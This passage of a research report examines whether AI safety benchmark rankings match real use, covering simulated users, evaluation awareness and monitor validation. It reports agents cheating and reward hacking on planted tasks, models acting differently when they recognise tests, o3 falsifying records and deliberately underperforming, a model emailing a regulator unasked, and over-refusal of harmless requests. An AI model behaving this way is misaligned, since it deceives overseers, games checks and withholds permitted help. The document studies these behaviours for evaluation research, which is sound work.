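The choice of models may also have raised the agreement between WildChat and Petri. Both sets of scores show similar trends over time, so some pairs may match simply because the newer model scores better on both. The comparison with real use was a harder test, because it involved ranking successive releases from one company on one behaviour at a time. This may be why WildChat agreed with Petri on 96% of pairs but with real use on only 64%.

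The judge might have favoured OpenAI's models, since it is one of them. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. The published Petri chart also lacked some model names, which the researchers inferred from release dates.

### Familiar prompts and new ones

Other comparisons have found far less agreement between safety tests. *SSP-Bench* (Deniz, Boshmaf and Khalil, 2026) ranked 24 models on newly generated prompts and compared the rankings with those from aiXamine, a leaderboard that uses fixed prompts. Its safety prompts were harmful requests that a language model wrote from records of real AI incidents. The two safety rankings had a tau of −0.016 (95% confidence interval −0.394 to 0.360), so there was no sign that they agreed.

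The main cause seems to be that aiXamine's safety score averages two kinds of test. Seven tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests, and two check whether its output contains harmful language. When Deniz and colleagues kept only the seven refusal tests, tau rose to 0.670 (0.478 to 0.841). The two harmful-language tests tended to rank the models in the opposite order to the new prompts.

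Two tests out of nine can have this much influence because most models do very well on the other seven. Suppose model X passes 99% of the refusal tests and 80% of the language tests, while model Y passes 95% and 98%. Their averages over nine tests are

X: (7 × 99 + 2 × 80)/9 = 94.8 and Y: (7 × 95 + 2 × 98)/9 = 95.7.

Y ranks higher, although it complies with five times as many harmful requests. When scores on one kind of test are clustered near the top, a few tests with more widely spread scores can determine the ranking.

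A second leaderboard only partly supports this explanation. On ten models that also appear in HELM Safety, the ranking by overall HELM score agreed with the ranking on the new prompts with a tau of 0.600. Using only HELM's refusal tests lowered the tau to 0.511. One HELM test, which penalises models for refusing harmless requests, ranked the models in roughly the opposite order to the new prompts (−0.511). Mixing different kinds of test can therefore distort a ranking but does not always do so.

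SSP-Bench also has new prompts for three other qualities. The table compares the old and new rankings of 14 models, using their published scores. Selection regret here is the loss on the new prompts, which stand in for real use.

| What the tests measure | Kendall's tau | Score of the old winner on new prompts | Best score on new prompts | Selection regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responding safely to harmful requests | 0.11 | 99.3% | 99.4% | 0.1 points |
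| Avoiding false answers | 0.77 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 0 points |
| Answering harmless requests | 0.59 | 99.7% | 100.0% | 0.3 points |
| Protecting personal data | 0.27 | 47.0% | 53.9% | 6.9 points |

For safety, the models' ranking on the old tests barely predicted their ranking on the new prompts, although the old top model was still nearly the best. This was partly luck. The model in second place, Phi-4, scored only 86.7% on the new prompts, and GPT-4o fell from 97.3% to 68.0%. Qwen3.5-27B rose from last of the 14 models on the old tests, with 85.6%, to third on the new ones, with 99.1%.

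The winner, Claude 3.5 Haiku, also refused about a third of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones, more than any of the other 13 models. A company that wants a useful assistant might prefer another model. An Anthropic paper of November 2026 makes a similar point, according to Business Standard. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score well on refusals, but a person in crisis may need a sympathetic answer and help finding support. The paper also recommends judging whole conversations, because a model may refuse at first and then comply after several follow-up questions. Two models that refuse single prompts equally often could differ greatly in how soon they comply when a user keeps asking.

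The new prompts are not a sample of real use. Deniz and colleagues favoured prompts that about half of a separate group of trial models failed, because such prompts best distinguish between models. This probably spreads the scores out more than ordinary traffic would, and may give too much weight to unusual requests. Repeating the process gave nearly the same safety ranking each time, with an average tau of about 0.93. But if the process leaves out some kind of real misuse, each repeat would probably leave it out too.

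### Two tests of cheating

Tests of AI agents raise similar problems. In *CheatBench*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave nine agents difficult tasks with an opportunity to cheat. In one task, the agent must use what a photograph shows to work out where it was taken, but the image's metadata point to a file with the coordinates. Reading the file counts as cheating, but noticing the pointer to it does not. An agent's overall score is the average of ten measures, one for each kind of task. Nine are cheating rates, and the tenth is how far the agent's estimates shift towards the user's views.

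Gray Swan, an AI safety company, measures something similar in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. The tracker includes 25 scenarios that test for reward hacking, according to an iAfrica report that draws on a TechCrunch article. Three of the reported rates are for the same model versions as in CheatBench.

| Model | Cheating rate, CheatBench | Reward-hacking rate, Gray Swan |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
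| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% |

Claude Opus 5.5 ranks far ahead of the other two models on both tests, but Gemini and Grok, which are only three points apart on CheatBench, swap places. The resulting tau of 0.33 means little with three models. Claude's large lead is more informative because it appears in both tests despite their different scenarios.

Matching exact model versions matters when comparing tests. CheatBench tested GPT-6 Astra, which cheated far more than Opus 5.5 (47%). Gray Swan tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the lowest rate, 0.8%. If we treated these as one model, the two tests would seem to disagree about which model is best, but OpenAI may have improved Astra between versions.

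Small leads can also disappear within a single benchmark. Infobae's *Las IA más tramposas quedan al descubierto, según estudio* (2026) reported in September that Astra had the lowest rate, 48.2%, in earlier CheatBench results that also included Claude Fable 5.1. In the paper, Fable 5.1 has a slightly lower rate than Astra, 46% against 47%.

IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* asks whether businesses should consider CheatBench's overall cheating rates when they choose a model. The rates for particular kinds of work suggest that businesses should look beyond the overall rates.

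| Model | Overall | Software engineering | Knowledge work | Board games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39% | 50% | 45% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46% | 10% | 100% | 2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 0% | 55% | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 72% | 0% | 100% | 82% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 15% | 55% | 100% |

The overall ranking of the nine agents correlates only weakly with their ranking for software engineering (tau of about 0.2). Opus 5.5 is a safe choice on either ranking, since it never cheated on the software tasks. But a company that could not use it and chose the overall runner-up for coding would get Muse Spark, which cheated on half of those tasks, even though neither GPT-6 model cheated on any.

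Even the software ranking depends on which opportunities to cheat the researchers planted. Phan and colleagues warn that an agent that scored low because it did not take these opportunities might still take others. Neither CheatBench nor the reported Gray Swan results include a count of how often each agent cheats in customers' own projects, which would be needed to check the ranking against real use.

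## Do simulated users, tools and scenarios give the same ranking as real ones?

Testing a customer-service agent requires customers for it to talk to and tools for it to use, such as an order database. In many benchmarks, language models play the customers, and sometimes they also generate the tools' outputs. This makes testing fast and puts no real customers at risk, but the agent that ranks first with simulated customers may not rank first with real ones.

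### Simulated customers

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, used real people in τ-bench, a benchmark built for simulated users. An agent handles customer requests about flights or online orders, and a program checks whether the database ends up in the right state. The researchers had 451 people play the customer across the 165 tasks, then gave the same role to 31 language models. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, succeeding 77.8% of the time with the easiest.

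The simulated customers gave the agent more help than real people did. In one task, a person who wanted to return an air purifier answered a request for their name and postcode with "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, wrote in full sentences and finished in three. About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's. Simulated customers also gave higher ratings. When GPT-5.1 and people rated the same conversations, GPT-5.1's overall scores were higher by 18% of the rating scale.

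These results are for one agent. The researchers tested a second agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, only with simulated customers, so the experiment can't show whether the agents would rank differently with real customers. The ranking could change if simulated customers help one agent more than the other. Suppose agent A succeeds with 80% of customers who volunteer every detail and 50% of those who don't, while agent B succeeds with 75% and 65%. If 90% of simulated customers volunteer every detail, A scores higher, at 77% to B's 74%. If only 30% of real customers do, B scores higher, at 68% to A's 59%.

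Simulated users can also reproduce the results agents get with people more closely than they reproduce how people behave. Across groups of tasks of similar difficulty, the agent's success rate with GPT-4o as the customer differed from its success rate with people by about 10 percentage points on average. On the same measure, separate groups of people differed from one another by about 8 points.

How a benchmark defines success may matter as much as who plays the customer. The people playing customers thought that 70.6% of the conversations the program marked as failures had succeeded, and that 33% of those it marked as successes had failed or only partly succeeded. Some of these people may have missed errors in the database, but ranking agents by their judgments could still give a different order from ranking them by the program's.

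Changing the simulator can also move an agent's score by more than the gap between two good agents. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), a GPT-4o agent's success rate changed by nearly 9 points when Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the simulated customer. Comparing two agents' published scores is therefore risky if different models played their customers.

Using the same simulator for every agent avoids that problem, and the choice of simulator may then have little effect on the broad order. *GAUGE* (2026) ranked 25 agents by a language model's judgment of their conversations and by automatic checks of the outcomes. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.94 with one company's model as the customer and 0.93 with another's. However, the judge's ordering failed on 31% of pairs of closely matched agents, compared with fewer than 1% of pairs that were far apart. A company choosing between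 two good agents is usually comparing a closely matched pair. All the customers were simulated, so this test would not detect whether both simulators were too helpful.

*SimulatorArena* (2025) has a more suitable design, because its assistants tutor both real and simulated users in mathematics or help them write documents. According to Zhou and colleagues, its simulators agreed better with people's evaluations when they had a profile of the user. This helps in choosing a simulator, but even a simulator with a profile may not agree with people closely enough to show which of two similar assistants is better.

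### People with medical questions

Some benchmarks leave the user out and give the model a complete question. Bean and colleagues (2026) tested whether knowledge measured this way helps people. They gave ten medical scenarios to 1,298 members of the public, some of whom could consult one of three language models. *Exploring patient trust in clinical advice from AI-driven LLMs like ChatGPT* (2024, since revised) reports that in this study the models did well on their own, but people who used them were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at identifying relevant conditions. Users and models often exchanged incomplete information, and users had difficulty acting on the models' suggestions.

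The same summary describes a similar result for experts. In a trial with 50 physicians (Goh et al., 2024), access to a language model did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning compared with conventional resources, although the model did well on its own.

A model's usefulness to a patient depends partly on whether it asks about symptoms the patient left out and makes its advice easy to follow. Two models with equal medical knowledge could differ in both. A simulated patient who volunteers every symptom would hide part of this difference. The comparison with a control group shows that high standalone scores did not lead to better decisions, but it does not show that the models' order reversed.

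### A bank's customers

The closest test against real use comes from the bank Nubank. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compared four versions of the bank's customer-service agent for card deliveries in Brazil, all of which had served real customers. For each version, the researchers took 1,000 real conversations and generated 250 with Snowglobe, a commercial simulator. A language model then checked every conversation for the same five kinds of failure, such as needlessly long answers. The researchers also tested a simpler simulator, in which GPT-5.6 Sol played the customer and made up the tools' replies.

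| Average failure rate | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Kendall's tau with real order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real customers | 40.8% | 43.7% | 36.3% | 29.7% | |
| Snowglobe | 33.1% | 55.6% | 33.8% | 30.3% | 0.67 |
| Simpler simulator | 45.3% | 43.2% | 37.9% | 45.7% | −0.33 |

Snowglobe ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the other two. A team that trusted it would have deployed version 4, with no selection regret. The simpler simulator, a capable language model with a good description of the job, ranked version 4 last and version 3 first. A team that trusted it would have deployed version 3 and lost 6.6 percentage points. Both simulators had the same kinds of background material, including descriptions of the agent's tools, but Snowglobe also planned which situations to cover and kept the tools' replies consistent within a conversation.

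The evidence for Snowglobe is limited because it covers only four versions. One in six random orders would have a tau of at least 0.67. Versions 1 and 3 differed by 0.7 points in the simulation, well within the margin of error, but by a clear 4.5 points in real customers' conversations. The real order also comes from the same language model's judgment of five kinds of failure, not from customers' opinions of the service.

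Alcobaça and colleagues then used simulation to choose which of their five versions of a broader card-management agent to test live. They selected the one that unnecessarily transferred the fewest simulated customers to human staff, 16.0% compared with 22.4% for the first version. In a live trial, the share of cases resolved without human help was 4.9 percentage points higher than with the old delivery agent. The new agent's net promoter score, the percentage of customers who would recommend the service minus the percentage who would not, was 36.7 points higher.

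The version chosen through simulation therefore did better with customers than an older agent with a narrower job. The trial didn't include the four versions rejected in simulation, so one of them might have done even better, and the improvement may have come mostly from features that all five versions shared.

The team's next choice raises a similar problem, because the first simulated results had not clearly favoured it. The team tried 29 configurations of the agent in more than 16,000 simulated conversations and picked one based on Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. In a live trial, that configuration resolved 8.8 percentage points more cases without human help than the existing model did, with no significant change in the net promoter score.

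| Simulated failure rate | Existing model | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering the right information | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Reissuing cards correctly | 25.2% | 25.4% |
| Looking up a card's status | 2.4% | 35.2% |
| Completing the conversation | 37.6% | 22.6% |
| Plain average | 17.2% | 20.9% |

A team that chose by the plain average would have kept the existing model. Alcobaça and colleagues instead treated the poor status result as a problem to fix and rewrote the prompt before the live trial. Simulation was useful here for finding a weakness rather than for choosing the best configuration. If they had relied on the first-round ranking, they might have discarded a configuration that later did well.

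Two of the researchers work for Guardrails AI, which makes Snowglobe, so an independent replication would be valuable. The study also ranks whole agents on service quality, so it provides no direct evidence that Snowglobe would rank monitors or safety training correctly.

### Simulated tools

Tools are harder to imitate than customers because their replies depend on things outside the conversation. When a coding agent asks for the contents of a file, the right reply depends on which version of the file exists and what the agent has already changed. A single coding task can involve hundreds of such requests. Testing with the real tools risks the harm the test is meant to prevent, because an unreleased model might leak data or damage a working system.

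An unrealistic tool can hide the difference between a careful agent and a careless one. Suppose one agent checks that a backup exists before it deletes a database, and another deletes it without checking. If the simulated tool reports a backup every time, both agents appear equally safe. Williams and colleagues note that unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave, so a simulation where every tool works would also leave out some of the situations in which models differ most.

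They used about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees to test ways of making simulated tools more realistic. GPT-5.5 redid the last turn of each session while GPT-5.4 wrote the tools' replies. GPT-5.4 could consult the original session, run harmless commands on a copy of the code from the session's date, search a database of past tool replies, and read from some live services without changing them.

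Another copy of GPT-5.4 then saw the real and simulated endings in random order and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had none of this help, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it. Random guessing would give 50%.

This is a large improvement in a difficult setting. However, the sessions came only from traffic for which OpenAI had the complete state of the code, so other sessions may be harder to imitate. The same model also wrote and judged the tool replies, so it could have missed flaws that another judge would notice.

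In a more direct check, the researchers had GPT-5.4 redo its own sessions in simulation, and it misbehaved at rates similar to those in the real sessions. That supports using the simulation to estimate rates, but testing whether it ranks models correctly would require real rates for at least one more model.

### Looking real and ranking correctly

A simulation that seems real to one model may look obviously artificial to another. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) showed language models pairs of transcripts, one from a test by Petri, the automated tester, and one from real use. Each model judged tests of itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the test as more realistic 66% of the time, compared with 12% for the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 3% for Claude Opus 4.7.

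The result also depends on which real transcripts the simulated ones are compared with. Ahlqvist and colleagues had Petri recreate 50 real coding sessions from their opening messages and refine the recreations to look more real. Sonnet 4.6 judged the recreation more realistic less than 20% of the time when comparing it with the real session for the same task, but about 33% of the time when comparing it with all 50 real sessions. In principle, a model could also judge one transcript more realistic than a second, the second more realistic than a third, and the third more realistic than the first, in which case no single score could rank the three.

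Even a consistent realism score would not measure whether a test ranks methods correctly. Nubank's experts correctly identified 84% of real conversations and 70% of those simulated by Snowglobe. Simulated customers typically wrote 111 words, compared with 19 for real customers. Snowglobe still found the best version of the agent, and its ranking mostly agreed with the real order, while the simpler simulator's ranking mostly reversed it. Yet a measure of text similarity barely distinguished the two simulators. By that measure, Snowglobe was closer to real conversations for two versions of the agent, equally close for one and farther away for one.

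Making simulated users seem more human can make their results less accurate. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini, which played the customers, to reveal information gradually, vary its tone and show frustration. Its politeness and the amount it revealed at the start moved closer to people's, but it expressed too much uncertainty. The average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated customers and with people grew from 18 to 29 percentage points. The experiment had only 50 tasks, and other instructions might work better.

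More realistic scenarios can affect models differently, so realism could change their ranking. Ahlqvist and colleagues had Petri draft several versions of each move in a test, then used a copy of the tested model to criticise them and choose the most realistic. Scores for concerning behaviour rose for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but fell for GPT-5.5.

The two sets of scenarios differed in content as well as realism. In the original tests, GPT-5.5 scored badly largely because it took drastic steps nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, when it found wrongdoing and had no one to consult. The realistic versions rarely created that situation. They more often placed a harmful request inside routine work, and Sonnet 4.6 went along with such requests more readily. The different changes in score therefore don't show that GPT-5.5 alone had recognized the original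 scenarios as tests. Both sets are simulations, so the study can't show which ranking better matches real use.

*On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) instead scores a simulator partly by how it ranks agents. A language model labels each user's reactions to an agent, adding a point when the user accepts an answer or ends the session and subtracting one when the user corrects or rejects it. The simulator's score depends on how closely its ranking matches a reference ranking, both in the order of the agents, measured by Kendall's tau, and in the gaps between them. When the paper applies this method, the reference ranking comes from real users' reactions. The score then reflects whether the simulator ranks agents as real users do, which is what matters for choosing an agent, although the same model labels both real and simulated reactions.

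### When a model recognises a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, could reverse a ranking only if several conditions held. First, the model must be able to tell a test from real use. Williams and colleagues gave complete transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from a test. It identified 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional tests, and mistook 5.38% of real conversations for tests. Its reasoning suggested that it relied largely on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. Some of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

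The model must also notice the test while it works, without being asked. This happens less often, at least openly. In two groups of alignment tests, GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test of its alignment in 1.2% to 26.8% of runs, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. These figures are a lower bound on how often it notices a test, because a model may recognise one without writing so. The rate at which it recognises a test when asked is probably closer to an upper bound.

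Recognising the test must then change what the model does. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, w its rate of misbehaviour in those runs, and u its rate in the others. Its measured rate is

(1 − a)u + aw.

If the model behaves in real use as it does when it doesn't recognise a test, its real rate is u, and the test understates it by a(u − w), where a is how often the model recognises the test and w is its rate when it does. If recognising the test doesn't change the model's behaviour, w equals u and the error is zero, whatever the value of a.

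Finally, to reverse the ranking of two methods, the error must differ between them by more than the gap between their scores. Suppose a developer compares two kinds of safety training, and both trained models behave perfectly when they recognise a test.

| | Before training | Training A | Training B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misbehaves when it doesn't recognise the test | 10% | 4% | 10% |
| Recognises the test | 10% | 50% | 85% |
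| Misbehaves in the test overall | 9% | 2% | 1.5% |

B scores better than A on the test, but it has only made the model better at recognising tests. A has cut real misbehaviour by more than half. The test also exaggerates A's benefit, showing a 7-point fall in misbehaviour when the real fall is 6 points, but it would still correctly rank A above no training.

This problem mainly affects comparisons of training methods and finished models. When several monitors are tested on the same recorded transcripts, the behaviour is the same for all of them, but awareness could still change their ranking by changing which kinds of misbehaviour the transcripts contain.

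Replaying real conversations largely avoids the obvious signs of a test. When GPT-5.2 replayed its own conversations, its rates on all three of Williams and colleagues' measures of awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of its rates in real use. Replaying therefore removes one possible source of error, but others remain, as the very low forecast for calculator hacking showed.

### Anti-scheming training and awareness

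In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, tried to train models not to take covert actions, such as hiding relevant information from the people they work for (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training*). They trained the models to reason about written rules against deception before acting. The models then took fewer covert actions, but they also recognised more often that they were being tested.

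Both kinds of training in the table would produce this pattern. A developer who looked only at the lower rate of covert actions could not tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. A rival method that left awareness unchanged would also be at a disadvantage in the test.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) recounts that OpenAI's o3 sometimes wrote that a task looked like a test of alignment, and that this awareness influenced how often it misbehaved. But a model can become more aware without safety training. During part of o3's training to improve its abilities, which came before any safety training and used no alignment tests, the share of alignment tests in which it expressed such awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

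Schoen and Nitishinskaya also studied metagaming, a broader category in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or oversee its work, beyond what is in the scenario. A model can do this without deciding whether it is in a test, and it can be wrong about what the grader wants. For example, it may recognise a safety test but conclude that the test rewards following a harmful instruction, so recognising the test could make its behaviour worse.

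More metagaming did not consistently lead to better or worse behaviour. In one test, the model fills in a survey about its goals, then must give a safety board a copy of its answers. During training to improve its abilities, o3 reasoned more and more about oversight in this test, but its rate of misaligned actions ended up close to where it started. The researchers also compared a version from late in that training with the o3 that OpenAI released after further training, including alignment training.

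| Test | Metagaming, before and after | Misaligned actions, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Falsifying records to avoid a penalty | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
| Deliberately answering questions badly | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |

In both tests, metagaming and misbehaviour moved in the same direction. If the model behaved well only because it was thinking about the grader, we would expect less metagaming to come with more misbehaviour. But these changes occurred in one model over a long period of training, so they also don't show that metagaming caused the misbehaviour.

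The results partly support the reply that the gains from anti-scheming training may be real. A model can become more aware of tests and also less inclined to deceive when it isn't aware of one, as with training A. In the record-falsification test, misaligned actions almost disappeared while open reasoning about oversight became rare, so such reasoning cannot account for most of the good behaviour there. But Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn that the model may have learned to leave this reasoning out of its written thoughts, and they can't yet tell whether it did.

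Comparing two training methods only on runs where neither model mentions a test would remove some of the distortion, but not all of it. In the remaining runs, a model may still have recognized the test without mentioning it, and these runs may be easier or harder than the ones removed. If one method leads models to mention tests more often, the two methods would also be compared on different cases.

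## How can one check whether a safety benchmark's ranking will transfer?

*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026), a paper on generative AI in fields such as education and healthcare, argues that researchers rarely validate benchmarks against the real outcomes they are meant to represent. A company that relies on a benchmark can do much of this validation itself. Suppose the company with the chat assistant has narrowed its choice to two monitors for cyber misuse, a probe (A) and a prompted monitor (B). A did better on a synthetic benchmark, and the company wants to know whether A will also do better with its customers.

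### Define the decision

The company should first write down what it is choosing and for which conversations. In this example, it will run one monitor for the next six months on every conversation in its consumer app, about a million a week, including conversations in other languages and with attached files. Its staff can review 2,000 alarms a week.

The company must also decide how harmful a missed attack is compared with a false alarm. Suppose A raises 2,000 alarms in a week and catches 60 attacks, while B raises 800 alarms and catches 50. A catches ten more attacks but raises 1,190 more false alarms, so it is the better choice only if one missed attack harms the company more than 119 false alarms do.

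The company can avoid this trade-off by setting the monitors' thresholds so that each raises 2,000 alarms a week. The monitor that catches more attacks then also raises fewer false alarms, so it is better however the company weighs missed attacks against false alarms. The company can set these thresholds by counting alarms on real traffic, without knowing which conversations are harmful.

It should settle all this before seeing any results. Otherwise, it could choose the definition of success that favours the monitor it already prefers.

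### Try to change the order on the benchmark

If changing an arbitrary detail of the test changes the ranking, there is little reason to expect the ranking to hold on real data. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, ran this check on three open-weight language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They varied the wording of the instructions, the number of worked examples, and how randomly the model chose its words. They also scored the models in two ways, using either the model's written answer or the probabilities it gave to a fixed list of answers.

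On XSTest, which measures how often a model refuses harmless requests that look harmful, all six possible rankings of the three models appeared among 48 combinations of settings. Five appeared even among the settings closest to common defaults. The sixth appeared only with more random word selection.

Counting orders can exaggerate the problem, because a single odd setting is enough to add one. Li and colleagues also calculate, for each pair of models, the share of settings that go against the majority:

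share = min(settings where A wins, settings where B wins) / all settings.

The share is 0 if one model never beats the other, and 0.5 if each wins half the time. On XSTest, the highest share for any pair was 14 of 48 settings. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, only five orders of the models appeared. But for one pair, 23 of 48 settings went against the majority, so TruthfulQA hardly gives an order for those two models that could transfer.

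Part of this instability came from mixing two ways of scoring. On TruthfulQA, the ranking was the same in all 12 settings that used answer probabilities, but the 36 settings that used written answers produced four different rankings. A team should therefore fix the details it has already decided and vary the rest. If its product will use written answers, the stable ranking from answer probabilities is not much help.

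Resampling the questions would not have revealed the problem. When Li and colleagues used random subsets containing 80% of the TruthfulQA questions, the ranking stayed the same at each of the four settings they checked, apart from one tie. They tested only three small, compressed models, so larger models or monitors may be more stable.

One can also vary the grader's instructions. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected six models' answers to 400 harmful requests and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade them with 12 different prompts. Although all 12 prompts used the same definition of harm, the share of DeepSeek V3's answers graded harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Most of the variation came from rewording a prompt. Changing its structure or giving the grader an expert persona had less effect.

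The rankings were more stable than the rates, with a mean Kendall's tau of 0.89 between prompts (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 0.96). DeepSeek V3 was always the least safe, and the reversals mostly involved models in the middle. For example, GLM-5 looked less safe than Claude Sonnet with nine prompts, safer with two and equally safe with one. The top place was less certain. MiniMax M2 had the lowest harmful rate, or tied for it, with every prompt, but when Zhang resampled the requests, its position relative to GPT-4.1 changed with the prompt in about half of the resamples.

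Zhang had no human labels to show which prompt was most accurate, but the results by topic are still useful to the company. Rates for copyright requests varied by 39.6 percentage points across the prompts, while cybercrime rates varied by only 3.5. The wording of the grader's prompt may therefore matter less for a cyber monitor than the overall figures suggest.

*The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the "benchmark lottery" hypothesis, that small changes in the tasks a benchmark includes can substantially reorder methods. To test for this, one can leave out one group of tasks at a time and see whether the ranking changes.

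Suppose a company compares safety methods A and B using four wordings of B's prompt, three training runs of A and two graders, which makes 24 combinations. If A wins in 22, the ranking is stable enough to be worth testing on real data. If A wins in only 13, there is no clear ranking to check. But a stable ranking can still be wrong, for instance if A has learned the stock phrases of the model that wrote the test cases.

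### Label the cases on which the monitors disagree

The company now runs both monitors on a week of real traffic. It can't label a million conversations, but it doesn't have to. For each conversation, let a be 1 if A flags it and 0 if not, let b be the same for B, and let y be 1 if the conversation is harmful and 0 if not. Adding over all conversations,

attacks caught by A − attacks caught by B = sum of y(a − b), and

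false alarms from A − false alarms from B = sum of (1 − y)(a − b).

When the monitors agree on a conversation, a − b is zero and the conversation adds nothing to either sum, whether or not it is harmful, so only the conversations they disagree on need labels.

Suppose both monitors flag the same 1,400 conversations, and each flags another 600 that the other does not. The staff label those 1,200.

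| | Flagged only by A | Flagged only by B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 600 | 600 |
| Attacks | 30 | 18 |
| False alarms | 570 | 582 |

A caught 12 more attacks that week and raised 12 fewer false alarms.

These labels do not show what share of all attacks either monitor catches. If 40 of the conversations that both flagged were attacks, A caught 70 and B caught 58. Those would be good results if there were 100 attacks that week, but if there were 1,000, both monitors would have missed more than 90%. A is ahead either way, but to find out whether either monitor is good enough to use, the company also needs to look for attacks that both missed, for instance by labelling conversations that a third, very different monitor flags.

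The reviewers should not know which monitor raised an alarm. Using a language model as the reviewer is riskier, particularly if B runs on the same model, because the reviewer's mistakes could favour B. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) shows that even a small bias of this kind can reverse a comparison. In its example, a change to a product raises the share of good answers from 63% to 65%. The grader recognises 90% of the old version's good answers but only 87% of the new version's, and correctly rejects 95% of bad answers from both. The measured share of good answers would then fall by 0.25 percentage points, and grading more answers would not correct this.

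### Preserved, reversed or unresolved

A lead of 12 attacks in one week could be luck. To find out, the company can use the paired bootstrap. It draws a sample of the same size at random from the week's conversations, allowing repeats, and recalculates A's lead using that sample for both monitors. It does this 10,000 times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

When attacks are rare, the standard error of the lead is roughly the square root of the number of attacks that exactly one monitor caught. Here it is √(30 + 18) ≈ 7, so the range runs from about −2 to 26. Because that range includes zero, one week is not enough. If the same pattern continued for four weeks, A would lead by 120 attacks to 72, with a range of about 21 to 75, and the company could conclude that A is better on this traffic. This calculation assumes the attacks are independent. If one persistent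 user made ten of them, the company should randomly draw users rather than conversations.

*Can Synthetic UAV Benchmarks Be Trusted?* (Zhi, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses such ranges to compare a synthetic benchmark with real data. It calls a pair of methods preserved if the ranges on both kinds of data exclude zero and favour the same method, reversed if both exclude zero but favour different methods, and unresolved if either includes zero. In the monitor example, the pair is unresolved after one week and preserved after four, assuming the range for A's lead on the benchmark also excludes zero.

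The researchers tested four systems that detect road debris in drone images, using 76 real images and 200 synthetic ones. All four scored lower on the synthetic images but ranked in the same order. However, only three of the six pairwise rankings were preserved, and the other three were unresolved. The preserved rankings were those placing Gemini 3.5 Flash above each of the other systems, and it came first in every resample. The study therefore supports using the synthetic images to identify the best system but not to rank the other three.

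The synthetic images also inflated some systems' false alarms much more than others'. Rex-Omni averaged 1.9 false alarms per real image and 10.2 per synthetic one, while Gemini averaged 0.3 and 1.2. The ranking held for the researchers' overall score, but a company especially concerned about false alarms would get a distorted comparison.

A second test compared four detectors of vehicles and pedestrians. All four scored higher on the synthetic images than on the real ones, and this time a different detector ranked first on each set.

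| Detector | Score on real images | Score on synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 20.5 | 26.4 |
| RF-DETR | 19.1 | 39.1 |
| YOLO11m | 19.0 | 31.4 |
| YOLOv8m | 18.3 | 31.2 |

Faster R-CNN went from first on real images to last on synthetic ones, so three of the six pairs changed order and tau is zero. A team that chose RF-DETR from the synthetic results would lose only about 1.3 points on the real images. Zhi and colleagues did not calculate ranges for this test, so some of the apparent reversals may be noise. The synthetic images also showed different situations, such as fires and water rescues, so the reversals may not be due to the images being synthetic.

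Agreement between two rankings is weak evidence when they cover few methods. Two rankings would agree perfectly by chance half the time with two methods, one time in six with three, and one time in 120 with five. The company can therefore use the four weeks of real data to decide between A and B, but can learn very little from them about whether the benchmark will rank methods correctly next time.

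### When real harm is too rare or too dangerous to sample

If the four weeks of disagreements had contained only two or three attacks, the company could not have ranked the monitors this way. It could still set the thresholds using real conversations, because nearly all of them are harmless, and would need to build only the attacks. It would then vary those attacks in each way that real ones might differ from the benchmark's, and check whether the monitors' order changes.

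The company can compare its test data with whatever real data it has to find differences worth testing. Zhi and colleagues did this with drone images of five kinds of scene. Pedestrians appeared in 81% of the real images of illegal parking and in none of the synthetic ones. In the water-rescue images, only 0.35% of the labelled objects in the synthetic set were as small as the smallest quarter of those in the real set. Zhi and colleagues do not claim that these gaps changed the detectors' ranking, but a team could test this by adding pedestrians to the synthetic images or shrinking the objects in them.

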